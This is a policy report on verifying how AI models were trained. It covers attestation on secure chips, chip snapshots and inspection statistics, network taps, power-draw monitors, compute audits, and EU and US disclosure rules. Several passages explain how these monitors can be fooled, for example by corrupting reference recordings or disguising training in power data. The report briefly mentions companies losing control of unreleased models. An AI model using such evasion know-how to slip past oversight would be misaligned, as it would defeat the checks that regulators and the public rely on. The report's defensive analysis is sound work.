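Hardware attestation requires trusting a few companies. The assumptions in Duddu's *Towards Verifiable ML Properties using Trusted Hardware* include a trustworthy manufacturer and attestation keys that have not leaked. Anyone who obtained those keys could sign a record of a run that never happened. When training uses an Intel processor with an Nvidia GPU, the verifier has to trust both, so using two manufacturers doesn't spread the risk. A false report from the processor could hide a different training program, and one from the GPU could hide a device that returns made-up results. A domestic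 regulator may accept this dependence, since it relies on the same companies' chips for much else. A government checking a rival's compliance with a treaty has more reason to worry that the rival could put pressure on a manufacturer. Open hardware designs would let each side look for hidden weaknesses, but both sides would also need to know that the factory had followed the design.

The developer usually has physical possession of the machines as well. In 2025, researchers published physical attacks that defeated the protections of current secure processors. PAL\*M and Atlas both exclude physical attacks from their security claims. FAR.AI's report suggests enclosures that prevent or record tampering, and describes work on detecting it from the physical properties of the hardware. These measures would make secret tampering more expensive. Even so, the report says that attestations from inside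 a data centre controlled by an adversary are probably not enough on their own against a well-resourced state, and recommends adding outside measurements.

Many chips, including Nvidia's A100, the generation before Hopper, have no protected mode. Even an H100 needs a host processor and virtual-machine software that support it, as *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) notes. A developer with both old and new chips could attest to its training on the new ones and do the rest on the old ones without attesting to it. AICert shows that a TPM can provide a weaker record on an A100, if the verifier trusts whoever runs the server. A regulator could instead require protected mode for large runs, but until older chips go out of use, it would have to account for them in some other way.

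The measured code may also have flaws, because a hash identifies a program without showing that it works correctly. If a bug lets the training program read an undeclared file, the attestation will still be genuine. Duddu and colleagues give the example of differential privacy, a training method that limits how much a model can reveal about any one person. Attestation can confirm that the developer used a certain implementation, but not that the implementation protects anyone. Balan and colleagues describe a similar problem with photographs, where an attacker who compromises trusted editing software could forge signatures on any image.

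The problem is worse because so much software is involved, including an operating system, GPU drivers and the training libraries. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* found that a hostile host could alter unencrypted queue markers in Nvidia's system and so repeat, reorder or omit some driver commands. The team could not assess the main path for GPU computations because Nvidia keeps that software closed.

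Developers of these systems can publish their code and keep the trusted part small so that independent experts can inspect it. If the training program is a trade secret, an inspector could examine it in private and certify its hash. Chantasantitam and colleagues used an automated prover to confirm that, under their assumptions, nobody can forge or replay PAL\*M's reports. The proof covers the exchange of messages but not the thousands of lines of training software behind them, and it treats the processor and GPU as a single trusted unit.

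### Hardware built for verification

Some researchers would prefer not to rely on AI chips' own attestations. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, describes an alternative. Network taps would record the traffic and make cryptographic commitments to the records. Verifiers would later check random samples in a facility with no outside connection, mainly by rerunning the computation on fast hardware. Only the small, simple devices that hash data, compare results and control what information leaves the facility would need very high security.

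Using taps that only hash traffic removes the need for an AI chip that both sides trust, and these devices are much easier to inspect than a GPU. But the verifier again faces the difficulties of replay. It can miss a few false steps, and it needs computations that it can reproduce. The taps must also capture all the relevant traffic.

Other proposals would add coprocessors that monitor a GPU's memory, or verification chips on the cards that connect servers to the network, but either would require new equipment in existing data centres. FAR.AI's report describes an approach by Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND that aims to avoid this. A verifier would challenge the machines to show what their memory holds, or to prove that they have erased it, and use the answers to help establish what the data centre is doing. The report also mentions efforts to develop open-source versions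 of the hardware behind confidential computing, and open designs for sensors that both sides could inspect to make sure they don't leak secrets.

Few of these proposals include a timeline. In May 2026, RAND and the companies Amodo and Lucid Computing were recruiting engineers to build prototypes of verification systems, but FAR.AI's report gives no delivery dates and describes many of the approaches as not yet ready for use at scale. One published estimate is 36 months to build a prototype of the zero-knowledge design described earlier, which also needs special hashing devices. If work had begun when that estimate appeared in June 2026, the prototype would be ready in mid-2029.

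## Detecting training that was never declared, 2023 to 2026

A complete and accurate record of one training run does not show whether the developer carried out another. The developer might have used different chips for the other run, or started it from the final weights of the declared run. A few days of such further training can add abilities that do not appear in the record. Comparing hashes would expose this training if the developer released the altered model, but outsiders have no file to compare if the developer uses the model only internally.

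A verifier looking for undeclared training has to start from the hardware instead of the training record. Large runs need thousands of chips, fast connections between them and a lot of electricity, all of which leave evidence.

### Chips that keep fingerprints of weights

Nobody can prove directly that a developer did not train something. Shavit therefore proposed in 2023 that developers account for what their chips did, so that any activity they could not explain would count against them.

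The first is a change to the chips, whose firmware (built-in software) would pause them at random moments and copy the weights in their memory to the owner's storage. The firmware would also hash each copy and keep the hash where the owner could not alter it. A large model does not fit on one chip, so each copy would hold only a piece of the model.

In the second part, the owner accounts for the snapshots. For every hash an inspector finds, the owner has to produce the matching piece of the model and a training transcript that leads to it. Each piece contains millions or billions of numbers, so a different training run is extremely unlikely to produce the same ones. The inspector checks the transcript on a neutral cluster with no outside connection, which keeps the owner's data private. Owners would need transcripts even for small jobs, because an inspector can't tell from one piece how large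 the whole model was.

The third part is a register of who owns every AI chip. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make sufficiently advanced chips, so an international body could count the chips where they were made. Inspectors would pick chips from the register at random, check their serial numbers, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. Shavit combines chip attestation with inspections because an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat attestation, though usually not without damage that an inspector could see.

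### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in a forbidden run. The chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of the run is

q = H/(aTC) × (1 − e^(−fT))

Here C is the number of chips in the register, a the number of operations a chip can perform per day, T the length of the inspection period in days, f the average number of snapshots per chip per day, and H the legal limit on operations in a single run. Snapshots taken before a run crosses the limit don't prove a violation, since the owner could still have stopped in time, so Shavit calculates the odds for a run that reaches twice the limit. The first factor is the share of all chips that the second half of the run must occupy. The second is the chance that a chip saved at least one snapshot during the period. After s inspections, the chance of having found evidence is 1 − (1 − q)ˢ.

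Suppose the limit is 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations and the world has 10 million chips, each performing 3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. The second half of the run takes about 38,200 chip-days, or about 1,270 chips working for 30 days. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of these chips will have saved at least one. The probability that a random chip holds evidence is therefore about 0.00012. For a 90% chance of finding such a chip, inspectors need to examine about 19,000 chips a month, or 232,000 a year. If one inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, this requires 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

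The number of inspections depends heavily on the size of the run. The table gives Shavit's figures for a 90% chance of detection within 30 days, assuming H100 chips, which are a third as fast as the chips in the example.

| Size of run | H100-days | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model | 3,640 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
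| PaLM, Google's 2022 model | 29,600 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Projected model, 280 billion weights | 115,000 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Projected model, 1 trillion weights | 1.47 million | 60 | 6,020 |

Further training of an existing model may be far smaller than any of these. A fine-tuning job of 100 chip-days would occupy three or four chips for a month, and inspectors would have to examine about half of the 10 million chips every month to have the same odds of detecting it. The design can therefore support a claim that nobody trained another very large model, but it cannot rule out further training of an existing one.

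Shavit's proposal also had practical gaps. Owners already had hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. AI chips also run other work, such as climate models, and Shavit knew of no simple way to distinguish this work from AI work in firmware, so some chips would have to be exempt. Shavit also left open how to check transcripts from a developer who already has the true one, then worked on this problem with Choi and Duvenaud in the proof-of-training-data protocol.

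Chip tracking remains central to later proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the size of training runs and verify the limits by tracking chips. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, because many data centres do not train AI and the chip supply chain is easier to secure.

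### Taps on the network

Firmware that logs weights has to come from the chipmaker. In its June 2026 system overview, MIRI looks for something governments could add to existing data centres within weeks or months. New AI chips would take years to arrive.

The network taps in this design hash the traffic, so the verifier holds only the hashes and the owner keeps the data. The verifier picks samples, and the owner must declare what work produced each one. Computers supplied by both sides then rerun that work and compare their results.

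For example, suppose a tap recorded a message leaving a server, and the owner declares that it was an approved model's answer to a certain prompt. If rerunning that model on the prompt gives the same message, the message matches the declaration. An undeclared model's answer would almost certainly differ. Traffic that the owner could not explain would also count as a violation. Taps on the cables between servers would also record the gradients exchanged during training, as in the zero-knowledge design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues.

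Tapping only the outside connections gives weaker evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that covers every link between a data centre and the outside world. It is meant to stop the results of hidden work from leaving, but it does not directly prevent the work. Further taps on the internal network could capture the numbers chips exchange as they compute.

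A successful rerun shows that the declared work could have produced the traffic, but the developer may have invented the work afterwards. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) suggest extra conditions that make such fabrication harder. The order of the training data must be verifiably random, as Choi and colleagues require. The checkpoints must improve at the rate researchers normally see as training continues. Any model in large-scale use must have a declared training history. This last condition would make a secretly trained model much less useful, because its owner could not deploy it widely without forging a history.

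MIRI wants records detailed enough to identify each pass of data through a model. It argues that totals, such as the share of computing power a company uses for training, reveal too little about compliance with more specific rules, such as a requirement to run only approved models. It also expects governments and companies to accept the system only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and preferably less than 1%.

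Faulty chips and software errors can also cause mismatches, so the two governments would need an agreed way to tell an accident from cheating. MIRI leaves open how they would do this. The overview is a working draft, open to corrections, and does not report a test of the complete system.

### Compartments too small for a large run

Another approach is to divide a data centre into compartments, each too small to train a large model, and show that they cannot be combined to train one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes fixed groups of chips, called pods, with fast connections inside each pod and very limited connections outside it. A more flexible version would replace the fixed groups with an adjustable cap on the number of connected chips or the total capacity of their connections.

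This works because training needs far more communication between chips than inference does. The gradients for a model with 405 billion weights take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. A single connection of 400 gigabits per second would carry them in about 16 seconds, and links between chips in a data centre are often faster than that. At a hundredth of that speed, sending the gradients would take 27 minutes for every training step, while a 1,000-token answer, at four bytes per token, would take about 8 millionths of a second.

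Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose limiting the connections between pods of chips so that large training runs would take, for example, 100 times as long. They think pods of around a hundred chips may be small enough, since developers usually spread training over thousands. To confirm that the pods stay separate, a verifier would need cameras, random inspections of the cabling, and checks on the supply of network equipment, but would not have to see any weights or data.

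Even 100 H100s, running at the full speed that Shavit assumes, could perform as many operations in 36 days as GPT-3's training required, and fine-tuning an existing model takes far fewer. Compartments therefore can't rule out small training runs, and neither can chip inspections. Developers may also find training methods that need less communication, which would require stricter limits.

### Measuring current and power

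A chip's power draw also indicates what it is doing. When many chips train a model together, each step has a phase of intense calculation and a phase in which the chips mostly exchange results and draw less power. Sensors outside the chip can record this pattern without using the owner's software, and the recordings don't directly reveal any weights or text.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp used a clamp-on probe to record the current in the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 GPU during inference and three kinds of training with 17 models. According to a later paper by Kimpson, a classifier trained on the recordings distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy, even for model families it had not been trained on. For one type of disguised training, detection fell to between 48% and 88%, but a second test raised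 it to at least 98%.

A classifier of this kind needs examples of forbidden work, including any disguises the verifier has thought of. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead trained a detector only on declared work and had it flag everything else. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of supply current on one H200, using a model with 168 million weights. The declared work was reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. For each five-second window, the detector calculated 25 features of the current, such as how much its strength varied, and scored how unusual the window was. Kimpson used separate recordings of declared work to set the score above which the detector raised a flag.

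The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor that raised an alarm when it flagged three of five successive windows. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

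That false-alarm figure is limited evidence because the GPU was idle for nearly all of the 8.8 hours and generated answers for less than half an hour. The monitor raised no alarm in that half hour, but so short a test is consistent with a true rate of up to about six false alarms an hour. The single alarm during idle time would correspond to about 120 an hour across 1,000 GPUs, so a verifier would need a way to combine the evidence from many sensors. An alarm also does not show that training took place, since the monitor was in alarm almost constantly when the GPU ran undeclared non-AI work. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which starts an investigation but does not settle it.

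The method also depends on the reference recordings of declared work. If they leave out a declared activity, the failure is usually obvious. For example, when the reference contained only answer generation, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time. A corrupt reference is more dangerous. If the operator trains a model during the recordings, the monitor can classify training as normal and miss it later, while raising no alarm on declared work. Kimpson therefore recommends that the verifier witness the recordings and spread them over several days. He also recommends regularly testing the monitor with known training that closely resembles the declared work, because a monitor that raises no alarms may be broken.

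A whole data centre may need only one power meter, rather than a sensor on every GPU. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the rhythm of training steps, roughly one per second, in a facility's total power consumption. The rhythm drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so they borrowed a method from sonar that follows a tone as its pitch changes. Two readings a second were enough to detect at least 96% of unconcealed runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They also tested eight ways of hiding the training. The most effective prevented detection in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of data was still enough to detect at least 87% of such runs. In small experiments, this concealment method also raised the computing power needed to reach the same result by 93% to 267%.

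These results come from simulated power data. The simulations gave nine-tenths of the workload's power to one main job, and the compliant and non-compliant versions had the same eight small training and fine-tuning jobs in the background. They therefore tested whether a meter could detect one dominant run, and a meter of this kind would probably miss a short round of extra training. Other work whose power use has a similar rhythm would also trigger it.

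None of these sensors can distinguish one dataset from another. A power meter may confirm a company's declaration that it is training a model, but the power curve will probably look much the same whether the training text is licensed news or pirated novels.

### Accounting for all the computing power

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and policy proposals on AI, published *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026). The paper proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their computing power between AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. The aim is to let companies show that they are deliberately slowing AI development.

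Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, work out the procedure:

1. The company logs every job with its GPU-hours, the type of chip, the time and the responsible user. For research jobs, which include training, it also logs the code and datasets. For inference, it logs the model, the number of tokens and whether the output will feed into training.
2. It converts the hours on different chips to a common unit and sorts the jobs by whether they could make AI more capable. It also estimates how much capacity stood idle.
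3. It publishes the totals, for example every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and short descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as not advancing capabilities.
4. An outside auditor verifies the report.

In an example of a company that is not slowing down, 64% of computing power goes to research that advances capabilities and 19% to serving customers, while 7% stands idle. Another 2% serves customers in ways that also produce training data. The rest goes to other research and to checking for misuse.

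According to Lifland, auditors must confirm that the computing power they can see is divided as reported, and that the company is not using any they cannot see. Lifland argues that nearly every proposal for slowing AI needs both checks, even one that only requires approval before each training run, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on chips the auditors cannot see.

Dean and Larsen think their basic procedure would not withstand the pressure to cheat that a real slowdown would create. They argue that, with additional measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even then. This figure is a reasoned estimate, not a trial result. They also admit that the boundary between research that advances capabilities and other research is hard to define, so some of the error would come from judgement calls.

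An error of 6% is small enough for the proposal's main purpose. In the proposal's examples, research that advances capabilities takes up 66% of computing power without a slowdown and 20% with one, and an auditor could easily tell these apart. But the same error is too large to rule out an undeclared run. If 6% refers to a company's total computing power, a company with 500,000 chips could misreport the use of 30,000, nearly twice as many as Meta used to train Llama 3 405B.

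Accounting would still make other methods more reliable. Baker and colleagues list it among their conditions because it limits the computing power available for forgeries. It also partly addresses MIRI's objection to totals, since the proposed log identifies individual jobs and an auditor could pick some to examine in detail.

### Verifying that nobody trains, or that training follows the rules

Researchers disagree about what to build first. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes inference-only verification from training verification. Inference-only verification would establish that the monitored chips do nothing except run permitted models, which could support a worldwide pause on training. Training verification would check that training follows agreed restrictions, such as a limit on total operations. Lui notes growing interest in inference-only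 verification and says that the plan *AI 2040* would start with it and add verified training later.

Inference is easier to verify than training. The weights of an approved model stay the same, so the verifier can keep one hash for each model and rerun any answer on its own, without checkpoints, optimizer state or training data. Under an inference-only rule, any sign of training is a violation, whatever its purpose. The rule still needs active checking, because most chips that run AI models can also train them.

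Some measures would be useful only under such a rule. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* considers erasing the chips' memory every few minutes, which would destroy new checkpoints before the developer could finish copying them to the servers that use them. It also considers rerunning so much of the output that less than 0.01% of the output's capacity could carry hidden data. The post argues that either measure would probably make training infeasible with current methods, and its guess is that developers would need at least a year to find a way around them. The memory measure is far from ready. In a first test by the company Amodo, verifiably erasing a single rack of servers reportedly took about 24 hours.

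Lui warns against devoting most technical and political effort to this work, but does not reject it. Inference-only verification fits a world in which governments have stopped all training, which they may not agree to do. Reinforcement learning also blurs the line between training and inference, because the model's answers during training come from ordinary inference. A verifier who sees only the answers cannot tell whether the developer will later train on them, so Dean and Larsen want companies to log this separately.

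Current tools do not yet give either side an advantage. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judges in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that none are ready to deploy. On this view, a treaty signed today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to reopen, perhaps first for inference.

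Inference-only verification is not enough to enforce a rule that requires developers to disclose how they trained their models. Such a rule allows training but requires developers to describe it truthfully, so the verifier has to examine the training itself. Inference checks could still reduce the amount of hardware to examine. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company that has slowed down, serving customers takes 51% of computing power. If a regulator could confirm that this share was used for nothing else, it would have to match only the remaining 49% to declared training runs and other work.

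## What a regulator could confirm about a disclosed design

The European Union and California already require developers to disclose how they trained their models, but these rules rely on written descriptions. The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* lists what every provider of a general-purpose AI model must document:

- the architecture and the number of parameters (weights)
- the design of the training process, with the main choices and the reasons for them
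- what the model is designed to optimise for
- the type and origin of the data, the number of data points, and how the provider obtained, selected and cleaned them
- the computing power, training time and energy used

Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also describe their evaluations, their fine-tuning and how the software components around the model fit together. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or expecting to reach it. The notice must include the amount of compute and how it was calculated, but the provider makes the estimate itself.

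The public gets less detail. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that all providers must publish a summary of their training content, partly so that copyright holders can exercise their rights. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form. For text collected from the web, most providers have to name only the largest 10% of the domains they used, so a small site may not appear. Under recital 108 of the Act, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, monitors whether providers publish the summary but does not check the training data work by work for copyright compliance.

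California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets. The summary covers the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, whether the data include copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer used synthetic data. The law creates no inspection power or penalty of its own. A second California law, SB 53, concerns the risks of the most advanced models. Under SB 53, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

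None of these rules requires a replayable log, an attestation or a cryptographic proof of training.

### What the authorities may demand

The European Commission can demand a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance with the EU AI Act, according to its *Article 91* page. If the provider's answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the power to demand information the foundation of enforcement, because the AI Office cannot judge compliance without reliable information about how companies trained their models.

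According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office can also evaluate the model directly if the documents are not enough or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. Article 92 does not mention visits to a company's premises.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, allows this access to include the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the internal state of the running system, which evaluators may inspect and change. The access can match or exceed what the provider gives its own employees. The Commission can make the provider switch off any logging of the evaluators' activity, so that the provider does not learn what they tested. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market on a preliminary finding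 that the provider broke the rules.

These powers are strong for the finished model but less clear for its training history, because the regulation does not mention training data, checkpoints or training logs. Its list of possible kinds of access is open-ended, so the Commission could argue that the list covers these records. The Commission could also request them as "additional information" under Article 91. But neither provision requires developers to keep them, and the Commission can't obtain deleted checkpoints by threatening a fine.

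### A filing under a hypothetical law

Suppose a law required developers to report design features that some scientists regard as evidence of possible sentience, the capacity to have experiences such as pain. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, lists 14 such features, drawn from scientific theories of consciousness. They include recurrence, in which part of a system feeds its results back into itself; a workspace of limited capacity that shares information with the rest of the system; and learning from feedback in order to pursue goals. The philosopher David Chalmers also discusses recurrence, along with lasting internal memory, in *Could a Large Language Model Be Conscious?* (2023).

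Neither work offers a test for sentience. Butlin and colleagues consider a system with more of the indicators a stronger candidate for consciousness. They also assume that consciousness depends on performing the right kind of computation, an assumption many philosophers reject. The hypothetical law would only need the features to count as evidence, and it would give developers a reason to deny that their systems have them.

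The table shows how a regulator could check each item in a fictional filing for a model with 70 billion weights. Earlier sections describe the demonstrations.

| Declared item | Strongest available check | Largest demonstration | Whom the regulator must trust | What a false statement could still hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights | Count them, and link the file to customers' answers with proofs of inference | 400 billion weights | The authors of the proof software | Another model on servers the regulator does not know about |
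| 64 layers of attention and "linear attention" | Run the declared code with the weights | Any model the regulator can run | Its own experts | Components outside the model file |
| No recurrence | Read the code | Any size | Its own experts | Recurrence under another name |
| No memory between conversations | Inspect the serving system and test it from a known state | None published | The company, for a full list of its systems | A memory feature added later |
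| 12 trillion tokens of web text, licensed books and synthetic text | Hash the data in secure hardware as the program reads them | Full training of 124 million weights | The chipmakers, and whoever examines the data | Forbidden books paraphrased in the synthetic text |
| Loss: next-token prediction | Replay random steps from a committed record | About 2 billion weights | The program that chooses the steps, if it runs on the developer's machines | A different loss in a few steps |
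| Rewards: correct mathematics and code, and answers people prefer | Regenerate and rescore sampled answers | A script for 0.5 billion weights, with no reported test against cheating | The makers of any outside tools the model used | What the scoring model prefers |
| 6 × 10²⁴ operations in total | Compare job logs with chip counts and power use | Single chips and simulated data centres | Whoever keeps the chip register and the meters | Training on unregistered chips |

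A regulator with European powers could already confirm the number of weights and the types of layer. It would load the weights into the declared code, run a sample of customers' questions through the model, and compare its answers with the ones customers received. Small differences might only mean that the company compresses the model before serving it. The count also needs careful wording, because a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token, so a single accurate figure can mislead readers about how much computation goes into an answer.

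The claim that the system keeps no memory between conversations concerns the software around the model, which may store notes from earlier conversations in a separate database. Evaluators could test it by asking the model a fixed set of questions, including what number it was told earlier, and recording the answers. They would then tell the model a random nine-digit number in a long conversation, open a new conversation and repeat the questions. With deterministic software and no memory, every answer should match the earlier one exactly. If the model produces the number, the claim is false. If all the answers match, the system may still have stored something that these questions did not reveal. The company could also add a memory feature later without changing the weights, and no record of the training would show it. A regulator would need to repeat the test or require an attestation of the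 serving software as well.

Training data matter to a sentience law because they shape what a model says about itself. A language model learns to talk about feelings from human writing, so these statements are already poor evidence of sentience. A developer could make them worse evidence by adding thousands of invented conversations in which an AI system denies having experiences. If the developer left these conversations out of the filing, the regulator would have to detect the added data, and the available tests are worst at detecting modest additions. A complete record that anyone can replay exactly would solve this, but the model in the filing is about 43 times as large as Open-1B, the largest model with such a record.

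Checking the loss would take little computation. With batches of 8 million tokens, the 12 trillion tokens make up 1.5 million training steps. If the developer used a different loss in 1% of them, replaying 300 random steps would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. On H100 chips working at 40% of full speed, those 300 steps take about 30 chip-days, compared with about 146,000 for this whole phase. Replaying them is possible only if the developer saved the full training state just before each of those steps, or replayed them during the run. A random sample would probably miss a different loss used in only a few steps.

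### Checking the compute figure

The guidelines of the European Commission (2025) include an annex on training compute. Developers commonly estimate it in one of two ways, and a regulator can compare the results. For pre-training, a standard rule of thumb multiplies the number of weights by the number of tokens and by six:

6 × 70 billion × 12 trillion = 5.04 × 10²⁴ operations

In the fictional filing, reinforcement learning accounts for the remainder of the declared 6 × 10²⁴.

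The other method starts from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the top speed of a chip and the utilisation, which is the share of that speed the chips achieved. If the developer used 8,000 H100s for 21.7 days at 40% utilisation, this also comes to about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

The two results agree, but both depend on figures from the developer. At 70% utilisation, the same chips could have performed 1.05 × 10²⁵ operations in the same time, which is above the European threshold. Large training runs rarely achieve 70%, and the regulator could check the actual utilisation by timing a few replayed steps. It would be harder to establish that the developer used only 8,000 chips, or used them for only 21.7 days. Electricity bills and job logs would help only with the chips that the regulator knows about.

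Even a chipmaker's own count of its chips may be disputed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that at a hearing in December, Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed Nvidia's chief executive on whether he had counted every chip shipped to a company called Megaspeed, amid allegations that chips had gone from there to China. A register that missed chips would weaken every check on total compute.

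Every statement in the filing could be true of the model it describes even if the company had trained a separate model with recurrent layers on other chips, without declaring it, and used that model only internally.

### From code to description

Proofs and replays can establish that a particular program ran. But someone has to decide whether words in the filing, such as "recurrence" and "preferred", describe that program correctly.

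Suppose that each "linear attention" layer keeps a running total, h, which it updates for every token:

hₜ = 0.5 × hₜ₋₁ + xₜ

Here xₜ is the layer's input for token t, and h starts at 0. For inputs of 4, 2 and 6, h is 4, then 4, then 8. Each value depends on the one before, so most people would call this recurrence. But a programmer can also calculate the third value directly from the inputs:

h₃ = 0.25 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 + 6 = 8

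Developers of such layers often train them with a version of the direct formula, which lets a GPU process many tokens at once, then switch to the running total when the model writes answers. The training code may therefore contain no loop from one token to the next, although the layer computes the same outputs in both versions. A proof that the training code ran would be valid whether or not the regulator called the layer recurrent.

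Ordinary attention raises a similar problem. When a language model writes an answer, it caches intermediate results for earlier tokens and reads its own previous words as input. Chalmers considers this a possible limited form of recurrence and memory. On that reading, nearly every current language model would have to declare recurrence. A stricter reading would count only loops inside the network itself, so a model made only of ordinary attention layers would not have to declare it.

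Lawmakers could avoid some of these disputes with a technical definition, such as defining recurrence as any fixed-size set of numbers that a layer updates from one token to the next. An automatic tool could then search the code for such a set, and a developer might even prove in zero knowledge that its secret code contained none. However, developers could design around such a narrow definition, for example by letting the set grow slightly with each token. A broader definition would be harder to evade but would require an expert to judge each design.

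That expert must be able to read the design. In the protocol that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose, the architecture stays in a private specification and the auditor sees only a hash. This is enough to confirm that the developer used the same specification throughout, or that a run stayed within its declared number of operations, but not to determine whether a layer is recurrent.

One solution is for an expert to read the specification in confidence and certify its hash, so that other people can rely on the certificate. European law could accommodate this. The Commission can already request source code, and the July regulation requires the Commission's outside experts to keep what they see confidential. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with providers over at least the previous 12 months. Two governments checking each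 other under a treaty would find it much harder to agree on an expert.

Reward signals are harder to interpret than layers, because a regulator can't interpret them from the code alone. The program that scores the model's answers might add two numbers, one from an automatic check of the mathematics or code and one from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. A replay could confirm both numbers for every sampled answer. It would not show whether the second model gives higher scores to answers in which the AI denies having feelings, since that tendency would lie in the second model's weights.

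The regulator could write 1,000 pairs of answers that are identical except that one in each pair includes such a denial, then run the scoring model on all of them. If the answer with the denial scored higher in 900 pairs, "answers people prefer" would be a seriously incomplete description of the reward. If it scored higher in about half, the regulator would know only that the denial made no overall difference in these pairs. To find out whether the company intended the effect, the regulator would need the instructions given to the people who rated the answers, and perhaps interviews with the staff who wrote those instructions.

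### The case for inspectors and penalties

A regulator might not need technical proof of training if people have to read the code and question the staff anyway. It could instead place inspectors in the company, demand documents, protect whistleblowers and punish false statements.

The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious American proposal of this kind. Its sponsors, two Democrats and one Republican, announced that it would include mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). They released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that the bill would embed government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally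 or release them. The Commerce Secretary could block a release.

Other proposals, none of which is law, would give the work to private auditors. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). It would require large developers to hire an auditor licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and to give the auditor sufficient access to company materials (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*). CAISI could revoke the licence of an auditor that lacked independence or used obsolete methods. Two later bills, Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, also rely on independent organisations.

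There is a good argument that such measures would be enough for a domestic regulator. A large training run involves many employees and leaves traces in code repositories, internal messages, dashboards, cloud bills and plans for the next model. A company that filed a false description would have to make all of these match it and rely on everyone who knew the truth to stay silent. An inspector with an employee's access could search the repository for the scoring program and ask its author what a line was for. If the filing said "no recurrence", a design memo about the new recurrent layers would show that it was false faster than any proof could. Fines of 3% of turnover, or the loss of the right to sell a model, would make most such lies not worth the risk.

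Inspection is also available sooner. It works for models of any size and does not require new chips, deterministic software or special network devices.

### Why inspection may not be enough

Critics of the present system think companies still control too much of the evidence. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations wrote to the leaders of the US Senate, citing that summer's incidents and several whistleblowers' accounts. They argued that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that voluntary transparency lets companies decide how much to disclose. They wanted mandatory, independent audits. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that claims about AI safety still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they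 choose.

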